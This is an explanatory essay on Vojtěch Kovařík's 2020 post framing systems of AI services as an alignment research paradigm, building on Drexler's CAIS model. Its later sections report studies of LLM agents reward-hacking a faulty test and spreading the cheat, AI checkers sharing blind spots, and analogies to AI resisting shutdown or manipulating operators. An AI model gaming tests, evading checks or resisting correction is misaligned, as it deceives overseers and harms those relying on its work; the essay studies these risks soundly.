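# Vojtěch Kovařík's "AI Services as a Research Paradigm"

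## What picture of AI did Kovařík start from, and what did he change?

*AI Services as a Research Paradigm* is a short post that Vojtěch Kovařík published on 20 April 2020 on the discussion site LessWrong and on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work. Kovařík specialises in AI safety and has a doctorate from Charles University in Prague, according to his profile on the academic directory PhilPeople. He wrote the post to advertise a longer document, *Systems of Services as a Paradigm for AI Alignment*. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want of them.) Both texts build on a model of advanced AI that K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, had set out a year earlier. In Drexler's model, the most capable AI is a large and growing collection of services that each do some task, with no single artificial mind at the centre. Kovařík wanted to make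 that model precise enough for technical research.

### Drexler's model

For decades, people who wrote about machines more intelligent than humans mostly imagined one such machine. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1966 that it could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), worked out the dangers. They usually wrote about an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single, generally capable AI that pursues open-ended goals of its own. Almost any open-ended goal gives such an agent a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, so a small mistake in the goal could bring it into conflict with the people who built it.

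Drexler thought this picture no longer matched what AI developers were doing. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published his response, the 210-page report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In a forum summary with the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) described the report's core idea as starting from the path by which people will develop general intelligence, rather than assuming that the path leads to a superintelligent agent.

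That path is research and development, which Drexler treats as a collection of tasks. If advances in AI gradually let people automate and speed up every human task, they will do the same for the parts of AI research that still need humans, and so speed up further advances in AI. This doesn't require any machine to rewrite its own code. Drexler could point to early examples from 2017, in which researchers used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to find better designs for neural networks and better algorithms for training them. He conceded that humans still had to define the range of designs to search, and he expected that to last for some time.

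Drexler's argument depends almost entirely on its opening supposition, which he offers as a hypothesis. He hardly needs more than that against his intended opponents, since anyone who expects an AGI agent already believes that machines will eventually do whatever humans can.

Drexler says AI development produces services, by which he means "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. The AI in use in 2019, such as translation, speech and image recognition, and internet search, fitted this description well. Even in a self-driving car, perception and planning are services that some components supply to others. AI development also consists of services, such as interpreting what a user asks for, suggesting how to build it, testing the result and upgrading it later.

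Drexler takes general intelligence to be an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. If capabilities correspond to services, then a set of services that includes developing new services has that ability, even if no single service is general. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop in Puerto Rico, he summarized the point by saying that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of" the "G" in AGI.

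Agents are still one kind of product in this scheme. Designing a training algorithm, building a benchmark and designing a chip are loosely connected jobs, and none requires universal competence, so Drexler sees no reason to combine them all in one self-improving agent. He prefers to separate development from use. For example, self-driving cars can send driving data from millions of miles a day to a central development service, which builds an improved version and tests it before release. Meanwhile, each car can run software that doesn't change as it drives.

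### A translator and an AGI agent

Drexler's worked example is language translation. A translator takes in text, returns text, and is then finished. Translating superbly might require deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of those. But optimising the system for both quality and efficiency pushes it to apply that knowledge to the text at hand, since computation spent on anything else is wasted. Developing a translator is also a task with an end. So in Drexler's view, a system could have superhuman knowledge of the world and still have no use for strategies about the world's future.

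An AGI agent with the same knowledge would score its actions with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Those outcomes would include the future state of the world. The table condenses a comparison from Drexler's workshop slides.

| | AGI agent | AI services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual form | A distinct agent | Many services on a network |
| What scores an action | One global utility function | The objective of the task at hand |
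| Default aim | Resources and autonomy | Finishing the task |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power, wider scope | Better and more focused work |
| How AI improves | The agent improves itself | AI research becomes automatic |
| Developers' experience | Little, because the situation is new | A lot, built up gradually |

One might object that the contrast disappears once the systems are capable enough. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts so as to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Highly competent systems should meet those conditions, so perhaps every such system, and every group of them, amounts to a utility maximiser.

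Drexler replies that the conditions are easy to meet. A system that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices, and neither can a translator that always gives the same output for the same text. However, there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and agents that compete or criticise one another's proposals need not jointly maximise anything. A user can also consult one service and then its rival, which would be impossible if the two were a single agent.

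I think Drexler is right that a highly intelligent system doesn't have to be an AGI agent. He doesn't claim that systems of services must stay free of agent-like behaviour. People could combine services into an AGI agent, and evolutionary pressure could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

Translation is also close to the most favorable example Drexler could have picked, because it has a clear input and a clear end. Running a company has neither, and he accepts that people will want AI that plans and acts in the world. For large undertakings, he proposes dividing the work into bounded tasks and leaving the choice of strategy to people. He expects competition to push people to hand some fast, tactical decisions to machines, but sees little pressure to hand over strategic ones, where speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. The translation example doesn't support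 this forecast about human institutions.

Drexler's model is partly a description and partly a recommendation. He argues that developers already build AI as task-focused products and that this way of working can extend all the way to superintelligent capabilities. He recommends that they keep to it deliberately, because it leaves room for competing systems, for critics and for testing before release. He also claims that AGI agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services provide. He considers it fortunate that the description and the recommendation agree, since developers will adopt safety measures more readily if the measures don't slow them down.

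Mixing forecast with advice makes the model hard to test. If a company builds an AGI agent and critics say the forecast failed, supporters can reply that the company ignored the advice. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, reads Drexler's more recent writing as an attempt to make readers aware of what people could build, not quite a prediction or a prescription. That may be the most sympathetic reading, but it doesn't much help someone who wants a definite hypothesis to work on, which is roughly what Kovařík wanted in 2019.

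### Where Kovařík's group got stuck

Kovařík's project grew out of the 2019/2020 AI Safety Research Program, which was for students and junior researchers. According to the organisers' page, *AISRP 2019*, 44 people applied, each with a research proposal, and 20 got in. After a five-day workshop near Oxford, they formed six teams, which refined their proposals, worked remotely for ten weeks and then met for eight days near Prague to draft technical reports.

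Kovařík thanks five collaborators from the programme: Cara Selvarajah, Chris van Merwijk, Francisco Carvalho, Jan Kulveit and Tushant Jha. He wrote the document himself, but says that many of the ideas were originally his collaborators' and that they might not agree with all of its arguments or its framing. Kulveit's biography at MATS, a research training programme, lists a past fellowship at the institute that published Drexler's report.

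The group planned to look over the technical problems in CAIS, pick one and study it closely. They had read Drexler's report and found many useful insights about systems of advanced services, but less about how to use the idea in technical research. They weren't sure how to define the basic concepts, how to model a problem, or even what the problems were. The document is largely a product of the considerable conceptual work they had to do before any formal work.

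The history of Drexler's report partly explains the trouble. Drexler assembled it from Google Docs he had released between December 2016 and November 2018. He warned in the preface that his framing of basic concepts had changed over that time and that he had made only a modest effort to standardise the terms.

Drexler, for example, describes services in two ways. In one section, a service is a task that someone or something performs for a client. Elsewhere he says that services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, and LessWrong's topic page *AI Services (CAIS)* uses those bounds as its definition. A personal assistant that works for one client indefinitely, on no fixed budget, fits the first description but not the second, so anyone who wants to prove something about services has to choose between them.

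Work on AGI agents had an easier start with formalisation because a utility function is already a mathematical object. In his draft summary of Kovařík's document for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah reported its explanation that so little research had followed Drexler's report because the concepts of task and service were hard to formalise. Kovařík replied under the post that he agreed with the points in the draft but felt it didn't fully represent his document.

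### Two changes of scope

Kovařík's group also studied a broader class of systems than Drexler's report, which is mainly about *comprehensive* services that together would be on a par with an AGI. Drexler uses "comprehensive" for a limit that a growing body of services approaches. Kovařík dropped the requirement that services be comprehensive because he associated existential risk from AI (the risk that it causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) with radically transformative AI, and thought AI could be radically transformative without covering every task.

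Services that could run most of a country's finance, logistics and weapons but were useless at biology would not be comprehensive, but they could still do enormous harm. The broader class lets researchers study systems that are still far from comprehensive. However, its boundary is vaguer, since there is no agreed test for "radically transformative".

Kovařík also included hybrid systems, in which people or institutions perform some of the services and AI performs others, because he thought it likely that even very advanced AI services would remain deeply entangled with services "implemented on humans". He pointed out that one can view human organisations and institutions as clusters of services.

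The post mentions policing as something that AI might automate. Software that dispatches patrols would depend on officers to act on its output, and the officers' work would feed into the courts, so a study of the software alone would miss most of its effect on the people being policed. Kovařík was still mainly interested in AI services, but he included human ones because he expected that to make AI's effect on the world easier to understand.

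Drexler's report already included people, who request services, guide the development of new ones and choose among strategies. He also notes that high-level services in human society rest on lower-level ones. Kovařík made the hybrid system of people and AI itself the object of study, so a researcher can ask what happens to the whole system when an AI takes over one person's part in it. This seems to be the more consequential of his changes. It makes the framework fit the world as it is, but the framework then covers nearly everything a society does, so a researcher needs some further reason to call a given problem an AI problem.

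Kovařík thought the services view might expose some new problems for alignment research and offer a new angle on old ones. He was more hopeful that it would suit discussions with the public, people in AI policy, and AI researchers outside the longtermist community, which gives great weight to the far future, because "AI currently takes the form of services, rather than agents." This argument is sensible, since a policy official in 2020 would have used services such as machine translation and search engines, but not an AGI agent.

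But it depends on the word "currently". In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, from 2023, Drexler still thought that the world looked like one of AI services, but large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had led him to think that general agents might be easier to build than people had thought.

The resulting document has six parts. After an introduction that readers of the post can skip, Kovařík explains the basic concepts with many examples, then describes several approaches to modelling and introduces a "simple abstract model". The remaining parts cover research questions and how to generate more, existing fields that seem relevant, and suggestions for reading and further work.

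## How does the framework define and model a system of services?

Drexler defines services as tasks, so Kovařík's framework first needed an account of what a task is. The following description of the document is based on the post, the passages that commenters quoted under it, and Shah's summaries.

Kovařík informally defined a task as a starting state and one or more desired end states, given some description of the world supplied by the context. Accomplishing the task means moving the world from the starting state to any of the desired ones. For a translator, the starting state might be one in which a letter exists only in English, and the desired end states would be all those in which an adequate French version also exists. There are many such states because a letter has many adequate translations. The definition doesn't specify who does the work, which suits a framework for hybrid systems.

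If the description of the world covers only the letter, it leaves out whether the translator kept a copy. Kovařík noted that someone has to decide which consequences of a task matter and which to ignore, and he called this the frame problem, after an old puzzle in AI. Shah replied that the frame problem is instead that people ignore the consequences of their actions by default, so they have to specify laboriously everything that shouldn't change. Kovařík corrected the passage. Both difficulties affect his definition. The desired end states of "build me a house" shouldn't include any in which the builder has cut down the neighbour's trees, and nobody can list every such exclusion in advance.

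As Shah read the document, anything that accomplishes a task counts as a service. A system of services is then a set of services that use one another's outputs. Drexler had described this layered structure, in which some services only coordinate others. He also adopted software engineers' habit of starting from a desired behaviour and asking how to implement it, instead of starting from a system and asking how it will behave. Two providers that deliver the same results are then the same service, even if they work differently inside.

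### The simple abstract model

Shah summarised the document's "simple abstract model" in words. The symbols below are an added shorthand.

A system consists of $n$ services. Service $i$ takes inputs $x_i$ and produces an output $y_i = f_i(x_i)$, where $f_i$ stands for whatever the service does. Each service has its own loss function $L_i$, which measures how badly it is doing, such as the number of errors in a translation. Training adjusts $f_i$ to make $L_i$ as small as possible.

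Services are connected through their inputs, since $x_i$ can include the outputs of other services as well as information from outside. In a diagram, an arrow runs from one service to another if the second uses the first one's output. The arrows can form loops, for example when a testing service reports faults back to a design service.

People or institutions provide some of the services, and for these the loss function $L_i$ is at best an analogy. Pay, rules and professional pride might play a similar role for a building inspector, but an inspector doesn't minimise anything as single-mindedly as a training algorithm does.

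Finally, the system's outputs produce a utility $U_h$ for each person $h$ involved, a number for how well the result suits that person. The model doesn't require any service's loss to reflect any person's utility, and allowing the two to differ is probably its most useful feature.

### A house with seven features out of ten

In the comments, Kovařík gave the example of building him a house he would like. The following illustration adapts his example and uses invented numbers.

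A client cares about ten features of a house, such as whether the kitchen faces the garden, and each feature has two equally likely options. A questionnaire service asks about the client's wishes. Its developers trained it to be brief, using a loss that counts each question beyond four, so it asks four. If the loss counted every question, the service would ask none. A design service receives the answers and chooses a house. Its loss counts the mismatches between the house and the answers.

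The design service matches all four answers, so its loss is zero. It has no information about the other six features and gets half of them right by chance. On average, the client gets $4 + 3 = 7$ of the ten features, although both services have perfect scores.

With $k$ questions, the expected number of features is

$$U = k + \frac{10-k}{2} = 5 + \frac{k}{2}.$$

Each extra question saves half a feature. Training the design service further on its present loss would gain nothing, because that loss is already zero. If the client finds answering a question less annoying than losing half a feature, the questionnaire should include all ten questions. The fault is in what one service passes to the other, so a developer who tested the design service alone would never find it.

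The same arithmetic applies when AI replaces a person in a hybrid system. Suppose an architect used to ask the four questions and learned three more preferences from the conversation. The design service then knew seven features and guessed three, so it got 8.5 right on average. Replacing the architect with the questionnaire lowers that average by 1.5, even though the questionnaire does exactly what its developers wanted and the design service hasn't changed.

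The model doesn't represent time unless a researcher adds it, so it doesn't cover a client who complains after moving in, or developers who retrain the questionnaire in response. It takes the loss functions as given, so it doesn't explain why anyone rewarded brevity, which is the natural question about this house. It also treats each service as a black box. If the design service could influence the questions, the diagram would show the same extra arrow whether the service was steering the client towards wishes that are easy to satisfy or just asking for clarification.

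Shah was surprised, while reading, that the human utilities mattered to the model, but his blunter criticism was that the document didn't use the model anywhere. Kovařík answered that he hadn't meant the text to focus on it. The post lists mathematical models under future work, and Shah's revised summary accordingly describes this one as something for others to build on.

Still, the criticism is fair. Nearly any organisation consists of parts with inputs, outputs and targets, so the model rules out very little. A researcher can judge whether the model includes the right elements only by using it to answer a question, as the house example does in a small way.

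### How the document generates research questions

The document's part on research questions explains how to think about research problems and generate lists of them, and it includes a list that Kovařík called reasonably wide but not exhaustive. Shah's draft summary covered only the list. Kovařík objected that the subsection on classifying questions seemed to him as important as the list it generates. Shah had left that subsection out to save words, and he added it to the LessWrong version of his newsletter.

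Shah's example of the classification is whether a piece of research considers one human or many. Kovařík also mentions a group of problems that come from changes in the environment, the system or its users. The house shows how such headings produce questions:

- The environment changes when a new fire code bans a material that the design service often chooses.
- The system changes when developers upgrade the design service and it starts to read blank answers as "no".
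- The users change when the client has a child and wants another bedroom.

Each of these problems changes when many people are involved. A faulty upgrade that spoils one client's house will spoil a town if thousands of clients use the service. Neighbours may also want incompatible things, in which case there is no single $U$ to compare with the losses.

Kovařík's high opinion of the classification makes sense given his group's early trouble finding problems to study. Someone who knows about hospitals or courts can use a classification to draw up a new list for those systems, whereas an existing list helps only with the systems its author had in mind. However, the two headings above don't rank the questions, and they don't identify the ones that need AI researchers, which was Shah's main complaint about the list.

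### Rulers and twitching machines

Shah thought the definitions of task and service were too broad. "Become supreme ruler of the world" counts as a task because it has a starting state and a desired end state, although it sounds like the goal of an AGI agent. Twitching at random can also count as completing a task, so a machine that twitches would be providing a service. Shah had no better definition and preferred to rely on the intuitive meaning of "task".

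Kovařík accepted the twitching machine as a valid service, though a stupid one that probably nobody would pay for. The ruler made him wonder whether the definition of a service was at fault, and he used the example of building him a house to explore this. A very service-like way would be to ask him some routine questions, select a matching model of house and build it by recipe, calling on other services. He could also imagine a very agent-like way. Such a system might study his habits, buy land, persuade the planning office and change its approach whenever something blocks it. Both ways begin with no house and end with a house he likes, so they accomplish the same task.

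Shah replied that he had no strong view about which definition was at fault, but he objected that together they didn't capture the essential difference between a service and an agent.

He was right about that, and the example of the house strengthens his case. If two systems accomplish the same task in such different ways, then defining a service as whatever accomplishes a task can't distinguish them. The difficulty comes from a habit Drexler adopted from software engineers, who deliberately describe a service without saying how its provider works. Much of what people mean by "agent" concerns how the provider works. Drexler also accepts that one can model an individual service provider as a rational agent, so services and agents overlap in his scheme.

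Drexler's conditions do somewhat better on Shah's examples. He says that an action performs a service only if it serves a client's purposes. That excludes the twitching machine, but not the ruler, because a general who wants to become dictator could be a client. His bounds on results, resources and time exclude an open-ended pursuit of power, but not a coup with a fixed budget and deadline. A usable definition would probably also have to limit the means that a provider may use, which again raises the problem of listing exclusions.

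Whether a service is an agent matters more for some research than for others. In the house example, the client gets seven features whether or not the design service is an agent. Someone who studies how errors pass from one service to another can often ignore the distinction, but someone who wants to argue that services are safer than agents needs it.

### Tools or agents?

The post itself lists the distinction among its open problems, under the heading "Tools or agents?" Many people, Kovařík wrote, seem to believe that an agent-like AGI and a fully automated, comprehensive system of services could have similar capabilities and yet differ in some fundamental way, but there was general confusion about what the difference is. He asked whether some framework could explain the similarities and differences, or dissolve them, and whether a formal definition of agency could tell the two apart. If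 the distinction holds up, he also wanted to know what it means to align each kind of AI. (A further question, about narrow and general algorithms, leads to economics.)

Aligning an AGI agent means, roughly, giving it goals that suit people. In the house example, no service has bad goals, but a loss function and the information passed along one connection need fixing. Kovařík thought that most classical AI safety problems also appear in systems of services, either inside single services or in system-wide variants. But he didn't yet know how to translate between agents and systems of services, or how far such a translation makes sense.

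*Decomposing Agency* (2024), an essay that credits Drexler as a major inspiration, partly provides the framework Kovařík wanted. It accepts that "agent" has no agreed formal definition and starts from four features that agents generally have: goals, planning capacity, situational awareness (an understanding of the circumstances) and implementation capacity (the means to act). A human has all four, but separate systems can also supply them, joined by "scaffolding" that passes information between them. The essay describes four ways to divide the features among systems.

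| Arrangement | The user supplies | The other system supplies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning advisor | Goals, awareness, action | Plans | A coach |
| Planning oracle | Goals, action | Awareness, plans | A doctor who prescribes home treatment |
| Agentic tool | Goals, choice of task | Action, with some local awareness and planning | An employee who builds a website to a brief |
| Autonomous agent | Goals | Everything else | A doctor whose patient is in a coma |

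*Decomposing Agency* defines planning capacity as a function that takes a goal and a description of a situation and returns an action that should help achieve the goal. This fits Kovařík's model without changes, with the goal and the description as the inputs $x_i$ and the action as the output $y_i$. A service could therefore plan very well without having goals of its own, much as a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in. But *Decomposing Agency* warns that developers may struggle to build strong, general planning without accidentally including some goal-directedness, which could distort the plans.

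This gives a better account of the two ways to build a house. When the work follows a recipe, the client supplies the goal, one service passes part of it on, another plans and others build. An agent-like builder takes the goal from the client and supplies nearly everything else. The ruler remains a problem, because a system that takes its goal from a would-be dictator could be as dangerous as one that has the goal itself. It is also unclear where an agent ends. *Decomposing Agency* asks whether those an agent pays to act for it should count as part of the agent. If so, the client and all the services might together be one large agent. In a later comment, a co-author said that the essay asks many more questions than it answers, and that another year of thought hadn't taken them much further.

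A commenter on the essay proposed a mathematical test instead. Under this test, an agent is something that maintains a boundary with its surroundings, where the boundary's state accounts for all the statistical dependence between inside and outside. The commenter claimed that anything able to persist this way must observe and learn about its environment. Another reader had looked for the proof and found only one example, which didn't obviously generalise. A third pointed out that bacteria in a perfectly stable environment could lose all their machinery for learning and still persist. Because of these objections, the test doesn't yet settle Kovařík's question about a formal definition.

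Several works from 2025 and 2026 treat agency as a matter of degree. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) reports a distinction much like Kovařík's, in which agents reach goals less through specified operations and more through goal-directedness. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of agency, which includes autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, but its experiments vary only autonomy. Similarly, the two house-builders could be equally effective and specialised but differ in how much they decide for themselves.

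Measuring these degrees is harder. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that includes a scale for purpose, from 0 for purely reactive behaviour to 4 for self-directed agency that lasts across contexts. Part of the test is whether a system keeps to its goal when someone tries to redirect it. That part would not separate the two builders if a stranger asked for a different plan halfway through, because a recipe-follower that ignores everyone except the client would also keep to the original plan.

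*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency purely by behaviour, as steering outcomes towards a target despite obstacles. Its example is a chess program that reliably moves towards checkmate, whatever the opponent does. This agent can also be an AI service, because a game of chess is a bounded task.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) comes closest to removing the distinction between services and agents. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well some formal model fits the system. On this view, whether a system is a service or an agent depends on which description better predicts its behaviour, and the answer could change with the situation. This seems too pessimistic as a guide to engineering, because even if goal-directedness depends on the chosen model, developers can still check what information a service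 receives, what it can do and when it has to stop.

The later work helps more with Kovařík's request for a framework than with his request for a formal definition. It suggests that Shah's essential difference may not exist, and that researchers would do better to record in the model who supplies each service's goal, how far the service plans, what it knows and what it can do. This would distinguish the two house-builders, but it wouldn't settle whether a whole system of services is an agent, because one service can supply the part of agency that another lacks.

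## What could go wrong in a system of AI services?

In the house example, every service did its job, but three features of the client's house were still wrong. Most of the risks that Kovařík and Shah named in the comments also come from how services depend on one another or on the people around them. Their list includes emergent agency (goal-directed behaviour of the whole system that none of its parts was built to have), errors that spread, correlated failures, blackmail, side-channel attacks, poor maintenance, unemployment, and problems that follow changes in the environment, the system or its users.

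Drexler had already listed some risks in section 14 of his report. He warned that people could use advanced services to build a dangerous AGI agent or to do deliberate harm. Services could also disrupt business models, employment, privacy and military security without anyone intending harm, and these conflicts are hard to resolve because both sides may have legitimate interests. Other services would please the people they harm, as addictive games already do.

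Nearly all of this concerns services that work as intended, whereas Kovařík's list is mostly about systems that malfunction. Both lists include unemployment and emergent agency. Drexler wanted more study of emergent agency because he saw "no bright line between agents and non-agents".

### Errors that spread

The simplest way for errors to spread is along a chain. Suppose that twenty services work in a row, each relying on the one before, and that each is right 99% of the time. (This is an added illustration with hypothetical numbers.) If their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is

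$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

Nearly one in five of the chain's results rests on an error somewhere, although each service tested alone would show an error rate of 1%. For the whole chain to be right 99% of the time, each service would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

A real system can do better than this if later services notice earlier mistakes, but it can also do worse. Several studies from 2026 are relevant, though none set out to test Kovařík's framework. In these studies, an "agent" is a language model that can use tools and act by itself for a while, which is much less than an AGI agent. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in six software frameworks for teams of such agents and tracked how many agents adopted it. In five of the six, every agent eventually did, even in some setups where certain agents were assigned to review the others' work.

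Bad behaviour can spread as well as bad information. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests. An honest agent would fail the faulty test or report it.

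When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked "rejected", still cheated.

Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission, and that agents learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Both explanations seem to be needed. The label made a large difference even when the code was identical, but many agents also copied a rejected cheat, which permission can't explain.

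Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record.

These results bear directly on Kovařík's concern about spreading errors. They also make the chain calculation seem optimistic, because it assumes a fixed 1% error rate for every service, while here one accepted cheat greatly raised the rate among agents that saw it. However, the effect depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better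 evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### Checkers with the same blind spot

An obvious protection is to have several services check each result. To add another illustration, suppose five checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all five miss a given fault with probability $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that the checkers share a blind spot covering 2% of faults, perhaps because developers built them all on the same model. Each checker can still miss 10% overall, if it misses everything in the blind spot and about 8.2% of the other faults. The chance that all five miss a fault is then

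$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082^5 \approx 0.02.$$

This is 2,000 times as high as before, although each checker does exactly as well as before when tested alone. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

Correlation has the opposite effect on a chain. If all twenty services in the earlier example failed on the same 1% of cases, the chain would be right 99% of the time instead of 82%. So building every service on one good model could make the system fail less often, but also make it less likely that any part of the system detects the remaining failures.

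Real AI checkers share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges who were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

Nine judges with the measured correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only $1/\rho$, or about 2.6, independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten other judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

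Buying checkers from different developers only partly prevents shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate them. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more errors if they have the same developer or base architecture, but also if they are individually more accurate. Correlated errors may therefore make up a larger share of failures as models improve.

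### Changes, attacks and lost jobs

Some dependencies between services become visible only when something changes. Suppose a surveying service always overstates the size of a plot by 5%, and the design service has learned to correct for this. If developers fix the survey, the designs come out about 5% too small, even though every test of the surveying service alone would show an improvement. The reverse problem occurs when a poorly maintained service stays the same while its users, the law or the services around it change. Kovařík thought such problems had important technical components, but conceded that it was debatable whether they were specific to AI.

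Blackmail and side-channel attacks involve someone who wants to exploit the system. The provider of a service that many others need could threaten to withdraw it, and a provider that holds private information could threaten to reveal it. In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns a secret from incidental traces of a system's work, such as its running time or power use, without breaking the protection around the secret. For example, a supplier who sees a design service request steel prices forty times in one evening might guess that its client is planning a tower. Dividing work among many services creates more connections for an attacker to watch.

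Kovařík included unemployment on this list because it could indirectly affect safety. If job losses led to unrest or even war, people might be finishing the most powerful AI systems in the middle of a conflict. However, a model of how services interact would do little to prevent unemployment.

### Translating the classical problems

Kovařík's doubt about translating the classical AI safety problems applies to some of them more than to others. Reward hacking, in which an AI games its tests, is easy to translate. Vaid's teams show a system-wide variant, in which agents that seldom cheat alone often cheat together. Resistance to correction is harder to translate. People can try to switch off or retrain a single AI, but a system of thousands of services may have no single switch or goal, and its clients may oppose changes just because they rely on it.

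Jan Kulveit, one of Kovařík's collaborators, proposed a general translation six months after the post, in *Box inversion hypothesis* (2020). The idea came from a retreat in late 2018, where Drexler and Scott Garrabrant were central to a long debate about approaches to AI safety, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. Kulveit's hypothesis is that the technical problems in agent foundations correspond approximately to some of those in CAIS, closely enough for some solutions to carry over.

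The name comes from circle inversion, a geometric transformation that swaps the inside and outside of a circle. It moves a point at distance $d$ from the centre to distance $R^2/d$ in the same direction, where $R$ is the circle's radius. Shapes that crossed before the inversion still cross after it. Similarly, one school of AI safety imagines a powerful AI in a box and fears that the box will burst. The other imagines humanity in the box and fears that a powerful AI economy outside may crush it.

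Kulveit (2023), in *Box inversion revisited*, explained the idea at greater length. The table combines pairs from both texts.

| In one powerful AI | In a system of services |
| --- | --- |
| A misaligned part develops inside the AI | A harmful pattern develops across many services |
| The AI's concepts don't match human ones | The categories used to regulate services don't match the dangers |
| The AI manipulates its operator | Services become addictive |
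| The AI resists shutdown | Feedback loops make the system resist change |
| People need the AI to accept correction | People need security services to stay stable |

In the first pair, training searches for an AI that scores well, and a part with some other aim might exploit a flaw in the search. Kulveit compares this with scientists competing for grants, where an imperfect way of choosing research projects has led to a process that serves none of the applicants. Each spends more time on applications to keep up with the others, but nobody ends up with more money, and anyone who stops loses out to those who continue.

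The competition for grants is a plausible way for a system to harm everyone in it, but it isn't clearly a case of emergent agency, because it wastes time without steering towards any goal. To show that a pattern has something like a goal, one would need evidence that, for example, it finds another route when someone blocks the first.

The last pair concerns corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction. Kulveit argues that a capable AI will tend to develop skills such as planning because they help with almost everything, but that no equally broad pressure pushes it to do what humans want. An economy has a similar problem. He noted in 2023 that workers received about 60% of national income in developed countries, which gives people a lot of influence over what the economy produces. He asked what would happen if that share fell a hundredfold.

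In Kulveit's reading of CAIS, security services would have to protect people in an economy of AI services. They would stop anyone from setting up a service to destroy the world, and would have to be strong enough that no other service could subvert them. He describes three ways this could fail: other services overpower the security services, the security services become a totalitarian dictatorship, or they evolve into something humans can't understand.

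Kulveit concedes that he has no satisfying formalisation, and that the paired problems share some properties but not others. He doesn't work through a solution that carries over in either text, although the claim about solutions is the more useful half of the hypothesis. He picked the pair about shutdown from about ten suggestions by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. A model's ability to continue the pattern shows that the analogy is easy to follow, but not that it is deep. The hypothesis is a good source of questions, but it does little to resolve Kovařík's doubt about translation.

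### Layers that please the next layer

Kovařík described a different mechanism in *Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition* (2023). It builds on *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, where the LessWrong author Raemon argued that organisations become more deceptive and less connected to their original goals as they add layers of management. In Raemon's account, only the top and bottom layers deal directly with reality, while everyone in between tries to look good to a supervisor.

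Kovařík conjectured that long chains of automation would have a similar problem. Some companies already used AI to screen job applications, and some applicants used it to write them. He asked what would happen once black-box AIs both wrote and screened most applications. The two systems might become very good at meeting each other's criteria while giving employers less and less information about who can do the job.

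The errors in the chain of twenty services were accidents, but in Kovařík's chain each layer learns to satisfy the next, so further training could make the results worse. He only conjectured this, and he wasn't sure how common long chains without people would be. A manager who commented on the post thought AI might reduce the number of layers, because a director freed from sitting through status reports could oversee twelve teams instead of six.

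### Teams of well-behaved AIs

If classical problems have system-wide variants, making each service safe isn't enough. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had a manager, who divided the work, and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Catching enough cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at 4,000 dollars each. Discharging the other 73 cost 500 dollars each, so the average was at least 1,445 dollars.

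With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task therefore didn't predict a good result on the other.

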